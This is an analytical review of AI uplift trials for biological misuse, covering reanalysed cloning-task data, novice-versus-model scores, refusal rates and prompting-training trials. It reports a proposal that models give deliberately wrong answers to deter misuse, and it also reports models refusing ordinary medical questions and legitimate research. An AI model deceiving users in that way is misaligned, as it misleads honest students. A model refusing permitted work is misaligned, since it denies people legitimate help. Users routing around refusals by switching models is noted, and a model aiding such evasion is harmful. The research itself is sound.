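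More motivation would probably have raised the success rate in both arms, but it would have raised the uplift only if AI helps determined people more than half-hearted ones. Determined people might get more from AI by checking the model's answers against other sources or asking several models the same question. They might equally spend the extra effort on watching videos and reading scientific papers, as RAND's most successful team did with the papers, and so need AI less.

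The rules also prevented participants from behaving as a determined person would. They could not study the tasks at home, and the study gave the AI arm access to the models only during sessions. Critics also object to the ban on posting questions in forums and contacting people, since a real attacker could do both. They would lift the ban for both arms, leaving the AI models as the only difference. That would make the trial more realistic, and it might well reduce the measured uplift, because a chatbot is most valuable to people who have nobody else to ask and the control participants could not ask anyone for eight weeks.

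## What the Active Site transcripts show about model errors and user errors

Few people in either arm of the Active Site trial completed the cloning task, and readers disagreed about why. Some took the result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through hands-on practice. Others thought that the mid-2025 models weren't good enough to help. Success rates can't show which explanation is right, because participants could fail either by following bad advice correctly or by making mistakes in carrying out good advice.

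In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a reanalysis that tried to tell these failures apart. They rebuilt participants' timelines from the study's records and compared what participants discussed with the models, what they requested and what they wrote in their laboratory notebooks.

### A step that needed no laboratory skill

The cloning task required participants to build two DNA constructs. Before any laboratory work, they had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. They had the sequences of all the pieces and both finished constructs, so they could make these choices entirely on a computer.

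Rodriguez and colleagues concentrated on this step because nothing later in the task could work without it, a model with enough context should have been able to get it right, and the notebooks made participants' choices fairly easy to check.

Hong and colleagues divided the task into steps, including requesting the correct materials. Sixty people in the AI arm requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Since only 12 went on to complete the task, it looked as though nearly everyone had known what to do and most had failed in the lab.

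However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. The original coding gave them credit because their requests included the right pieces. By that rule, a person who asked for all 17 pieces would also have passed. Someone who is unsure has good reason to request extra pieces, but still has to decide which ones to use. The notebooks showed that many people used the wrong ones.

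In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what the researchers measured in any experiment and what claims that supports. Hong and colleagues measured what participants asked for, which is weak evidence of whether they knew which pieces to use.

### From 56 correct plans to 29

Rodriguez and colleagues recoded the step by the pieces each person used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used a wrong combination, including the four already counted as wrong in the original analysis. Another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method.

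| Step | People in the AI arm | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

The four percentages multiply to the overall success rate:

0.78 × 0.55 × 0.88 × 0.41 ≈ 0.16, or 12 of 77.

Under the original coding, the success rate in the lab was 12 of 56, or 21%. The recoding almost doubles that rate without changing the number of people who succeeded.

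The recoding also changes the explanation for most of the failures. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 did not complete the task. The original coding placed 44 of those 48 failures (92%) after participants had selected their materials. In the recoded data, 31 people had the wrong pieces or method, and only 17 (35%) failed after getting both right. Most of the 48 were therefore following a plan that could not have succeeded, regardless of their manual skill.

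It is harder to explain why some people never requested materials. Some of them may have stopped coming. Thirteen members of the AI arm left the study early or missed too many sessions, and two of them withdrew within 48 hours without using the models.

### Why the 41% does not apply to everyone

If good advice had led all 60 people to use the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the AI arm, well above the control arm's 18%, but this estimate is speculative.

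But the 29 people with a workable plan were not a random sample of the 60. They may have been more careful, known more biology or started earlier, all of which would also help in the lab. The people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed anyway, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. If the 31 people with a faulty plan had used a correct one, the number completing the task could have been anywhere from 12 (20% of the 60) to 43 (72%), and the data alone cannot narrow this range.

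The 41% is also an imprecise estimate for people similar to these 29. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

Coding only the last attempt may have introduced another error. Participants who completed the cloning task typically needed two attempts. A participant might have chosen the right pieces, spoiled the experiment, concluded that the pieces were wrong and switched to others. The recoding would count this person as a selection failure, even though the trouble began in the lab, and the lab success rate would look too high. Someone who found the right pieces in the final week and ran out of time could instead be counted as a lab failure, which would make the rate look too low. Coding every attempt would show how common each case was.

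In the last step, participants had to have their products sequenced, interpret the results and submit two constructs without unacceptable errors, as well as handle liquids. According to Hong and colleagues' data, 22 people in the AI arm made at least one correct or nearly correct construct, but only 12 completed the task. Some of those who failed had therefore done much of the laboratory work successfully. However, the task was simpler than real-world cloning, so 41% may be optimistic for work outside the trial.

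### The same question for the control arm

The recoded sequence covers only the AI arm. Fourteen of the 76 control participants completed the cloning task without any advice from a model.

If controls with a workable plan also succeeded in the lab 41% of the time, then roughly 34 of them (14 ÷ 0.41) had such a plan. That would be 45% of the control arm, compared with 38% of the AI arm. The numbers are too small, and the assumption too uncertain, to conclude that the models made planning worse. But they are no evidence that the models made it better, even though a language model might be expected to choose the pieces well.

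Hong and colleagues found that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates, but this finding relied on the lenient coding, so it needs checking too. That coding would have favored the AI arm if, for example, the models encouraged people to request more spare pieces, or the control arm if the models encouraged people to commit to one answer early.

Bad advice can therefore explain why the AI arm gained no advantage on this task, but not why most of the control arm also failed.

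### Dividing the blame between model and user

A wrong piece in a notebook does not prove that a model recommended it. The participant may have ignored a correct answer, copied an idea from a website or asked the question without giving the model the sequences.

The transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice, including several consequential mistakes that, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make. But the older models also had trouble with low-quality prompts, which makes it harder to separate model errors from user errors, because a model's answer may be wrong only when the prompt is poor.

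An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose that an older and a newer model answer the same question many times, and that these are the shares of correct answers:

| | Weak prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 60% |
| Newer model | 80% | 90% |

For a beginner with the older model and a weak prompt, learning to write a strong prompt would add 40 percentage points. Switching to the newer model would add 60. Doing both would add 70 rather than 100, because the two improvements fix many of the same mistakes. The share of the beginner's failures due to poor prompting therefore has no single correct value.

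The example also shows how AI proficiency can matter less as models improve. A strong prompt adds 40 points with the older model but only 10 with the newer one. If real models have changed in this way, realized uplift will move closer to available uplift, and a trial with ordinary novices will be better evidence of what a skilled attacker could do. A short course in prompting will also change the result less.

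Benchmarks may understate this kind of progress because experts usually write the questions. In the example, an expert using strong prompts would see accuracy rise by half, from 60% to 90%, while a beginner using weak prompts would see it quadruple. A null result from novices in 2025 could therefore become outdated faster than gains in standalone model scores would suggest. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift.

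### Newer models still need checking

Choosing from 17 pieces is much easier than designing a whole experiment. *BenchBench-Cloning*, a benchmark published in October 2026, tests models on designing cloning experiments and writing protocols. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed only 27.0% of the protocol tasks. The models often reasoned poorly about the purpose of the experiment and left out something important, such as a control, but they seldom lacked basic knowledge.

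With ten attempts at each task, GPT-6 Astra produced at least one valid solution for 36 of the 50 protocol tasks, or 72%. The increase from 27% to 72% helps only someone who can recognize the valid attempt. An expert might discard the bad protocols after a few minutes' reading, while a novice could easily spend a week on one of them. *BenchBench-Cloning* warns that current systems are convincing enough to mislead the people most likely to rely on them.

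The reanalysis suggests that skillful prompting matters less with newer models, but the benchmark suggests that judging the answer still matters a great deal, at least for complete experiments. Agents that check their own work might make that judgment less important too, and *BenchBench-Cloning* recommends testing whether they do.

Results from the UK's AI Security Institute are more favorable to the models. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes the biological findings in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts with access to AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for producing a virus as those with only the internet. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that models were significantly more useful than PhD-level experts for troubleshooting.

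A fivefold gain in writing protocols would not necessarily produce a fivefold gain in finished experiments. In the Active Site cloning task, giving all 60 people a perfect plan would have only doubled the number who succeeded, even by the optimistic calculation above, so AISI's figure and a modest effect in the lab could both be right. To compare the two sets of results properly, researchers would need the same step-by-step counts from both.

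### Coding the conversations

The Active Site reanalysis shows how much can depend on one coding rule. Researchers should start by listing the decisions that mattered, such as which pieces to use, and writing rules for judging each one. They should settle the rules on a small sample of transcripts before applying them to the rest. For each decision, they need to establish what the participant told the model, whether the model's advice was right, and what the participant did next.

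| What the model advised | What the participant did | Likely source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, although the prompt contained what it needed | Followed the advice | Model |
| Wrong, after a prompt that left out necessary information | Followed the advice | Both |
| Right | Did something else | User |
| Right | Followed the advice, but the experiment failed | Handling, materials or chance |
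| Nothing on this point | Chose alone or used a website | Not the model's advice |

Coders will be unable to classify some transcripts and will need a way to record that. *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyze biological data, includes useful instructions for reviewing transcripts. The reviewer must describe what happened without words such as "failed" or "mistake", support each label with a short verbatim quotation, and rate its confidence in the judgment. If the evidence is missing, the reviewer must label the cause as undeterminable instead of guessing. The reviewer in *OmicsBench* is a language model and the transcripts come from agents working without people, but human coders could use the same rules.

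Hindsight can also bias coders, because a person who knows that an experiment failed will tend to find something wrong with the prompt. The simplest remedy is to cut each transcript at the moment of decision, so that the coder rates the prompt and the advice without seeing the result. Two people should independently code at least a sample of the transcripts and report how often they agree.

Blinding is especially valuable when the researchers already have a view. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), published on SecureBio's blog nine days before the reanalysis, argued that inexperience in the lab is a weak barrier to misuse. Mak also co-wrote the reanalysis, whose results favor that view. This overlap is a reason for others to repeat the coding, but not a strong reason to doubt the counts, because anyone with the notebooks can compare the recorded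 pieces with the known answer. That comparison leaves less room for opinion than rating the quality of a prompt.

The transcripts cover eight weeks of conversations from 77 people, so researchers will be tempted to have a language model code them. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) describes a sensible precaution. Before using a model to extract information from the transcripts of all five workshop groups, the researchers compared its output for two groups with an independent human analysis and found that the results largely overlapped.

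The same paper cites an error rate of 1.2% for strict hallucinations alone, and 12.4% when the count also includes partial matches and the facilitator's words coded by mistake. In an uplift trial, a mistake similar to coding the facilitator's words would be crediting the participant with an idea that came from the model. At 12.4%, automated coding would misclassify about seven of the 60 people who requested materials, more than the four who used the wrong method.

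### Matching chats to notebooks

To connect a piece of advice to an action, researchers have to put messages, requests for materials, notebook entries and test results in chronological order. They need both the chat log, which shows what a model recommended, and the notebook, which shows what the person did, because the two can differ. Someone may ask three models the same question and follow the second answer, or read a correct answer and forget it by the next session.

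Notebooks have gaps, and novices may record what they meant to do instead of what they did. Physical evidence can reveal some of these errors. In the cloning task, participants could submit samples for sequencing and get the results within 24 hours, and researchers could then check whether a sample matched the DNA pieces recorded in the notebook. But a failed assembly may leave nothing to sequence, and the novice may not know whether the plan or their own technique was at fault.

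### Replaying prompts on other models

Replay means sending a participant's original prompt to a different model and grading the new answer. The user's wording stays the same, so a better answer must come from the model or its settings. Researchers can also keep the original model and have an expert rewrite the prompt. The two comparisons fill in a table like the invented one above. Graders should not know which model or prompt produced an answer, and each prompt needs several runs because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

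If the expert rewriting the prompt adds a fact that the participant did not know, the improvement reflects knowledge of biology as well as skill at prompting. Adding a sequence that the participant had but forgot to include is a better test of AI proficiency alone.

Replaying a participant's messages to a newer model works best for the opening message of a conversation. A participant's fifth message responds to the fourth answer, which the newer model might never have given. Researchers can give the new model the old conversation up to that point, but then its answer builds on the old model's mistakes. Without the uploaded files, researchers also can't faithfully replay the questions that Active Site's participants asked Claude about photographs.

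They must also match the tools and safeguards, or they may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. And they should save the original answers, because developers withdraw old models. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) reanalyzed a benchmark of 600 questions. Its creators had fixed 45 faulty questions after the original tests, but one of the seven models was no longer available to answer the fixed versions. To keep the comparison fair, the reanalysis dropped those 45 questions for every model.

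The Active Site prompts will also become less useful for replay because the reanalysis published the correct pieces and method, and models trained after November 2026 may have seen them. For those models, researchers would need an equivalent puzzle with new sequences, along with prompts that copy the original participants' omissions.

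## Novices with public models compared with the models alone

Researchers can check whether users are missing out on help by giving the models the participants' questions directly and comparing their scores with the participants'. This is quicker than replaying old prompts, which takes careful reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues did this in their trial, which SecureBio ran with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The trial used models from mid-2025 and was published in February 2026.

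### Ten people answered most of the questions

The trial had 57 participants and eight sets of tasks. Forty-seven had a background in science or technology and did the coding work, which consisted of three tasks with a five-hour limit and a virology design exercise with a 13-hour limit. The other ten had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered the six sets of questions and had between an hour and a half and six hours for each question.

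Most of the comparisons between novices and standalone models rest on ten people, so one or two who were unusually good with AI could noticeably raise the average. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, says some participants were new to biology but had experience with prompt engineering or testing models. Ten people are too few to show how much that experience helped.

Participants alternated between the AI arm and the control arm from one task to the next, so the same people produced both sets of scores. This controls for differences in ability, including AI proficiency, much better than randomly assigning ten people to separate arms would. The drawback is that someone who learns some biology from a model can use that knowledge on the next control question, which makes the uplift look smaller. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the trial, suggests having a person try the same question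 first without AI and then with it, but concedes that some of the improvement might then come from having already struggled with the question.

In the AI arm, Gemini 2.5 Pro received about a third of all messages, more than any other model. Participants used Deep Research, which had an hourly limit, on only 37.5% of tasks. Every half hour they recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it. They could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last check, so some may have given up while the models could still have helped.

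### Why accuracy did not rise 4.16 times

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as the controls, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the odds were roughly

0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053 without AI, and 0.17 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.205 with it.

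Accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The odds ratio calculated from these percentages is 3.9, slightly lower than the published figure because the percentages are rounded.

The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies grows as success becomes more common. If controls had answered half the questions correctly, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have raised accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times as high. At a baseline of 5%, the interval around the odds ratio corresponds to an accuracy of between 12% and 27% with AI, so there is a clear gain but its size is uncertain.

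The 4.16 also can't be compared directly with the 1.4 from the Active Site trial, because the 1.4 is a ratio of success rates. At a baseline success rate of 20%, it would correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.6.

*Novice Uplift?* objects that 17% is a low level of competence. However, the 5% and 17% are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for variability, and they probably describe a typical question. If most questions are very hard and a few are easy, the average score will be higher. The scores on individual tests give a better idea of what people could do. Novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it on a virology troubleshooting test, and 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it on a test about human pathogens. Both tests were demanding, and people had to select every correct option and no incorrect ones. Biology experts with only the internet scored 22.2% and 31.0% on the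 same tests.

The largest difference was on a coding task that involved designing pieces of DNA that fit together. Novices scored 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without it. Many people with similar models chose the wrong pieces in the Active Site trial, but they had to recognize for themselves which questions to ask, whereas Zhang's participants had technical backgrounds and a self-contained problem.

AI made no significant difference on the long virology exercise, where the AI arm scored 53.4% and the control arm 58.2%. All participants had received the main scientific paper on the subject, so there was little left to find. Both arms scored zero on the most sensitive coding task.

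None of these tasks required laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes a case where that limitation would matter less, in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment and trained staff or an automated laboratory carries it out. Neither this trial nor Active Site's tested that combination.

### How the models scored without a person

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
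| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench, on practical research skills | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model), 10.7% (average model) |

The most striking result is in molecular biology, where experts without AI scored 32.5%, higher than the novices with AI but lower than the best model. A novice who copied that model's answer to every question would have scored almost twice the novices' average. A gap of 24 points on 40 questions is unlikely to be due to chance.

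On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, the novices instead scored higher than the best model, 27.8% to 21.1%, but chance could easily explain the difference. The trial used only 18 of the exam's questions, so 27.8% is five correct answers. With a 21.1% chance of getting each question right, the novices would still have got at least five right about one time in three. Zhang and colleagues see the result as a sign that conversation between a person and a model helps with less structured questions. That may be true, but participants also had up to four hours for each question and could search the web.

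The near tie on the pathogen test is a comparison with the average model, and refusals may have lowered that average. In its own tests, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of these questions. Suppose that four models could each score 55%, but one refuses 90% of the questions and the graders count refusals as wrong. The average is then

(55 + 55 + 55 + 5.5) ÷ 4 ≈ 43%.

A novice with access to all four models could still use the three that score 55%, so one who matched the average would get noticeably less than the models could offer.

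### What the gap says about users

These tests should have required little AI proficiency, because experts had written the questions and participants could paste them in without knowing how to describe the problem. 80.5% of participants asked a model directly for an answer at least once, so poor wording is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. Participants may instead have chosen a weaker model or changed a correct answer after receiving it, either of which would also be a failure of AI proficiency.

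Scale Labs concludes that risk depends on how people use models as well as on what the models can do. The gap between novices using models and the models alone supports this, and trials in medicine have found similar gaps. But the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much skill the users lacked.

Comparing novices with the best model favors the models, because researchers learn which model was best only after grading the answers, which participants cannot know when they choose one. Hindsight does not fully explain the models' advantage, though, because even the average model beat the novices on most of the tests.

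Testers also set models up differently than novices do. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, for example, it used an extra-high reasoning setting with the developer's biology filters turned off. A novice using an ordinary chat window might get a worse answer from the same model because of the product's settings, and training in prompting would not fix that.

Novices scored higher than the average model on the long virology exercise, but the comparison is too uneven to be useful. Participants received the main paper, while the models had to find the literature themselves. Part of the final subtask was accidentally left out of the participants' instructions, so graders scored people on seven criteria and models on ten. Two of the four models also refused most or all of the prompts. Any of these differences could explain the novices' higher scores.

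No way of counting refusals is perfect. Scoring them as zero shows what a user gets from one safeguarded model, but it combines how often the model refuses with how capable it is. Leaving out refused questions can mean comparing models on different questions. Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the molecular biology test under this second method, after refusing more than half of the test. It is also unclear what counts as a refusal. On one coding task, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 typically submitted a partly correct answer even when it had refused to help.

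There is therefore good evidence that available uplift exceeded realized uplift on the molecular biology questions, and it probably did on LAB-Bench too. The evidence is too weak to quantify the difference, and a person working with a model can score higher than the model does alone.

The models have also improved. The same version of GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on the molecular biology test, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 60% for its successor, more than ten percentage points above the best model in the 2025 trial. These scores come from models with some safeguards removed. If novices still scored only about 25%, the gap between them and the models alone would now be much wider. But novices may score higher too, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give better answers to poor prompts, and novices may also be less likely to choose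 one model's wrong answer over another's right answer.

### Checking the models and deferring to them

Zhang and colleagues asked participants to write about each task when they finished it. A language model then sorted these notes using 21 yes-or-no codes, such as whether the writer had checked a model's answer.

Of the participants, 83.1% mentioned at least once that they had tried to verify what the models told them, and 51.9% expressed doubt about which model to believe. The first figure includes both people who checked a single fact and people who checked everything.

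The percentages are also less precise than they look. They match fractions of 77 (83.1% is 64 of 77), but the trial had only 57 participants, so some people must have been counted more than once, perhaps because they worked on several tests.

Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, as one would expect if the models knew much more than the novices. On the virology test, unaided novices were right about 5% of the time. A novice who overrules a model that is right 40% of the time will usually give a worse answer, unless they can tell when the model is wrong.

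Participants were poor judges of whether their own answers were right. When people in the AI arm were 100% confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for controls, so AI improved their judgment somewhat. But a novice who feels certain that a model is wrong still has little reason to trust that feeling.

Comparing models' answers can help users find errors. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini disagreed about a virology question and researched the disputed point further. Such a disagreement shows users where to look even if they can't spot the error themselves, but this check fails when the models make the same mistake.

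The link between deference and accuracy doesn't prove that deferring helped. On an easier question, the models are more likely to agree and to be right, and a participant has little reason to doubt them. On a hard question, the models may disagree, so the participant does more independent work and still gets the answer wrong. Deference and high scores would then go together even if deferring made no difference to anyone's answer.

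Deferring to the models is also bad advice when they are often wrong, as they were in the Active Site cloning task. Novices cannot easily tell in advance which tasks those are.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped mainly by correcting major errors. Using a statistical model, they estimated that AI raised the frequency of such corrections by 37.2 percentage points, with an interval from 5.6 to 66.5. The unadjusted figures differ by only 6.6 points, at 16.9% in the AI arm and 10.3% in the control arm. The two methods also give opposite results for feeling overwhelmed. The modeled estimate is an increase of 39.5 points with AI, while the unadjusted share was 10.4% with AI and 20.6% without it. They warn against using the unadjusted figures to compare the arms, but such large disagreements are a reason not to rely heavily on either set.

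Notes from the AI arm were also about twice as long, and Zhang and colleagues think the notes often contained text written by a model. If so, the codes partly reflect how models write rather than what people did.

### Did 89.6% have no trouble with safeguards?

The notes of 89.6% of participants did not mention difficulty getting information because of the safeguards. The figure is often reported instead as the share who had little such difficulty. Scale Labs, for instance, writes that nearly 90% indicated "no meaningful barriers". The suggested topics for the notes included times when a model was unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but not refusals specifically, so someone who met a refusal and tried something else might not have thought it worth writing down.

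The coding of refusals was unreliable too. A separate code for refusals by a language model applied to 24.7% of the AI arm, more than twice the 10.4% coded as having difficulty with safeguards. It also applied to 22.1% of the control arm, who had no model that could refuse them. Control participants wrote about how a model might have helped, so some may have speculated that it would refuse. Others may have received the wrong code.

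*Novice Uplift?* makes a different objection, that nearly all the tasks were too harmless to trigger safeguards, with the long virology exercise the only plausible exception. If that were right, it would be unsurprising that no one complained.

SecureBio's refusal figures contradict this for at least some models. Opus 4 refused questions on both the molecular biology and pathogen tests, and GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the pathogen questions. The pre-release GPT-5.5, with its biology filters off, refused only 0.1% of them. Refusal rates on the same questions can therefore range from almost none to almost all, depending on the model and its filters.

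Participants in Zhang's trial had several models in one tool, so if one refused to answer, another might. Opus 4 was added about halfway through. *Novice Uplift?* rightly criticizes the trial for not tracking whether people switched models after a refusal. Without that information, the 89.6% figure may mostly reflect the most permissive model available, and it does not show that any particular company's safeguards were ineffective.

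Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations. The trial provides good evidence that safeguards did not stop novices from making large gains. But it can't show how much the safeguards reduced those gains, because no group used the same models without them. The AI arm scored zero on the most sensitive coding task, which could be due to the safeguards or to the task's difficulty. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a task of this kind, the safeguarded version refused outright and a helpful-only version achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded. That comparison shows that safeguards affect what a model does when working alone, and a trial with both versions could measure their effect on novices.

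Zhang and colleagues also argue that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a user can recognize a refusal and look elsewhere. Scale Labs recommends considering this approach, and *Novice Uplift?* calls it the study's most actionable finding. However, the trial did not compare wrong answers with refusals, and deliberately wrong answers would also mislead honest students.

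Safeguards have changed a lot since 2025. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Fable 5 refused some ordinary medical exam questions on subjects such as anatomy and physiology, but the paper could not establish which safeguard was responsible. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals rose by almost 30% within three months. BioTIER tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* argues that refusals now disrupt legitimate research.

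If Zhang and colleagues repeated their trial with such models, more people would probably complain. But safeguards still vary widely between products, and a novice with access to several models would need only one that answered. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk questions in BioTIER and answered 99% of the safe ones, while the strictest models refused more than 90% of the high-risk questions.

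## Trials that varied or measured training in AI use

Novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues scored lower on some tests than the models they were using. Training might narrow that gap, but none of the misuse trials described so far randomly assigned participants to receive or not receive training in AI use. The Active Site trial, for example, gave everyone its four-hour course. The most useful evidence on training therefore comes from trials with consultants, doctors, members of the public and programmers, though some of it applies to misuse better than the rest.

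### A prompting overview for consultants

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first released as a working paper in 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a prompting overview of videos and documents on how to use the tool well. The last two groups had the same model, so the difference between them measures what the overview added.

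About half the consultants developed and marketed an imaginary shoe, in 18 tasks that the team expected GPT-4 to do well. The rest worked on a business case that the team designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong without careful guidance. Figures in a spreadsheet seemed to show which of a company's brands had the most potential, but details in interview notes changed the answer.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
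|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe project: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Business case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business case: quality of argument out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Business case: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

On the shoe project, GPT-4 raised quality by 1.31 points, and the overview added another 0.18, about a seventh as much. The added gain was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but the evidence for it was weaker when shoe-design specialists regraded the answers (p = 0.07). Better prompting could add little because the team had picked tasks on which simple prompts already produced good work.

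On the business case, the group with the overview did worst, although the overview should have had a better chance to help there because users had to steer the model and check its conclusion. The 11-point gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). A rough 95% interval runs from the overview group scoring 1 point higher to it scoring 23 points lower. The overview may have done no harm on this task, but there is no sign that it helped.

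Consultants with the overview also finished the business case about five minutes sooner than those with GPT-4 alone, a significant difference, though they had not been faster on the shoe project. The overview may have made people more willing to accept an answer that looked complete and so led them to spend less time on the interview notes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not test this directly.

AI users made better arguments for their recommendations, even when the recommendations were wrong. The graders did not know the correct answer, so they could give a high score to a persuasive argument for the wrong brand. Misuse trials in which experts score written plans have a similar weakness, because fluent writing may raise the score of a plan that would not work.

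This experiment's warning applies to misuse trials better than its effect sizes do. The consultants were working in their own field with a 2023 model, and they had the evidence they needed to catch the error. Most novices in the Active Site cloning task would have found a wrong recommendation harder to spot. A course that teaches people to get fuller answers but not to check them could lower their success on tasks that the model often gets wrong.

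### Two physician trials with very different results

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4 but received no training in prompting it. Graders scored the physicians' reasoning and suggested next steps as well as the final diagnosis.

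Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% with a prompt that the researchers had refined over several rounds.

Goh and colleagues suggested that training in prompting might help. Physicians may also have stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. A prompting course would help with poor prompting but might do nothing for a doctor who gets the right answer and rejects it.

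The trial recorded how often physicians used language models. Those who used them more than once a month gained 5 points from access to GPT-4 (−7 to 16), while the others lost half a point (−8 to 7). The gap between the two groups is about 5.5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so experience could have helped a lot, hurt or made no difference.

Researchers can also try to fix the prompting problem without training anyone. In response to the result, a team built instructions for working with a physician into a custom version of GPT-4 for the trial in *From Tool to Teammate*. If such a tool works, users need less AI proficiency, and the difference between trained and untrained groups should shrink.

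*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial that ran in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025 and had a much more favorable result. Its 58 physicians had 75 minutes to work through up to six cases. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and those with conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (22.8 to 32.2).

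All participants in this trial first took a course. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specified at least ten hours on using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output. LUMS, the university where some of the researchers work, says the course lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognize when the AI was wrong.

Both groups in Pakistan took the course, so the trial could not show how much it contributed to the difference between 2 points and 27.5. To measure that, the researchers would also have needed a group of untrained doctors with GPT-4o.

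Comparing the two trials does not fill this gap, because they differed in much more than training. The Pakistani doctors had a newer model and more time. The Pakistani control group also scored far lower than the American one (43% against 74%), which left more room for improvement.

One way to allow for the different starting points is to calculate how much of the model's advantage over the control group the physicians obtained. In the US trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the controls and physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points above them. In Pakistan, GPT-4o alone outscored the doctors using it by 11.5 points, so it was about 39 points ahead of the controls. The shares are

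2 ÷ 16 ≈ 13% and 27.5 ÷ 39 ≈ 71%.

The greater room for improvement therefore does not explain the whole contrast, although both the 2 and the 16 are imprecise. Training or deference could account for the rest. Doctors who find the cases difficult may accept the model's answer more readily, which would raise their scores even if they were no better at prompting.

The task also matters. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 US physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage patients' care. Researchers from the same three medical centers as in Goh's trial ran this trial over the following months. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, whereas Goh's trial had a null result, and the different questions were apparently enough to produce the change.

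The physician trials are strong evidence that access to a capable model does not guarantee much uplift in misuse trials, and weaker evidence that a long course can increase it. Physicians can judge medical advice better than biology novices can judge biological advice. LUMS reports that the Pakistani doctors beat the AI in 31% of cases, so their own knowledge was useful. A course might help novices less than physicians because novices have less knowledge to combine with the model's answers, or more because they have fewer reasons to reject good answers.

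### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a later trial in Pakistan that tested whether trained doctors could catch a model's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

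Doctors with the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference, averaged over all six cases, was 14 points (8.3 to 19.7). If the errors had no effect on the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores on the three altered cases by about 28 points on average.

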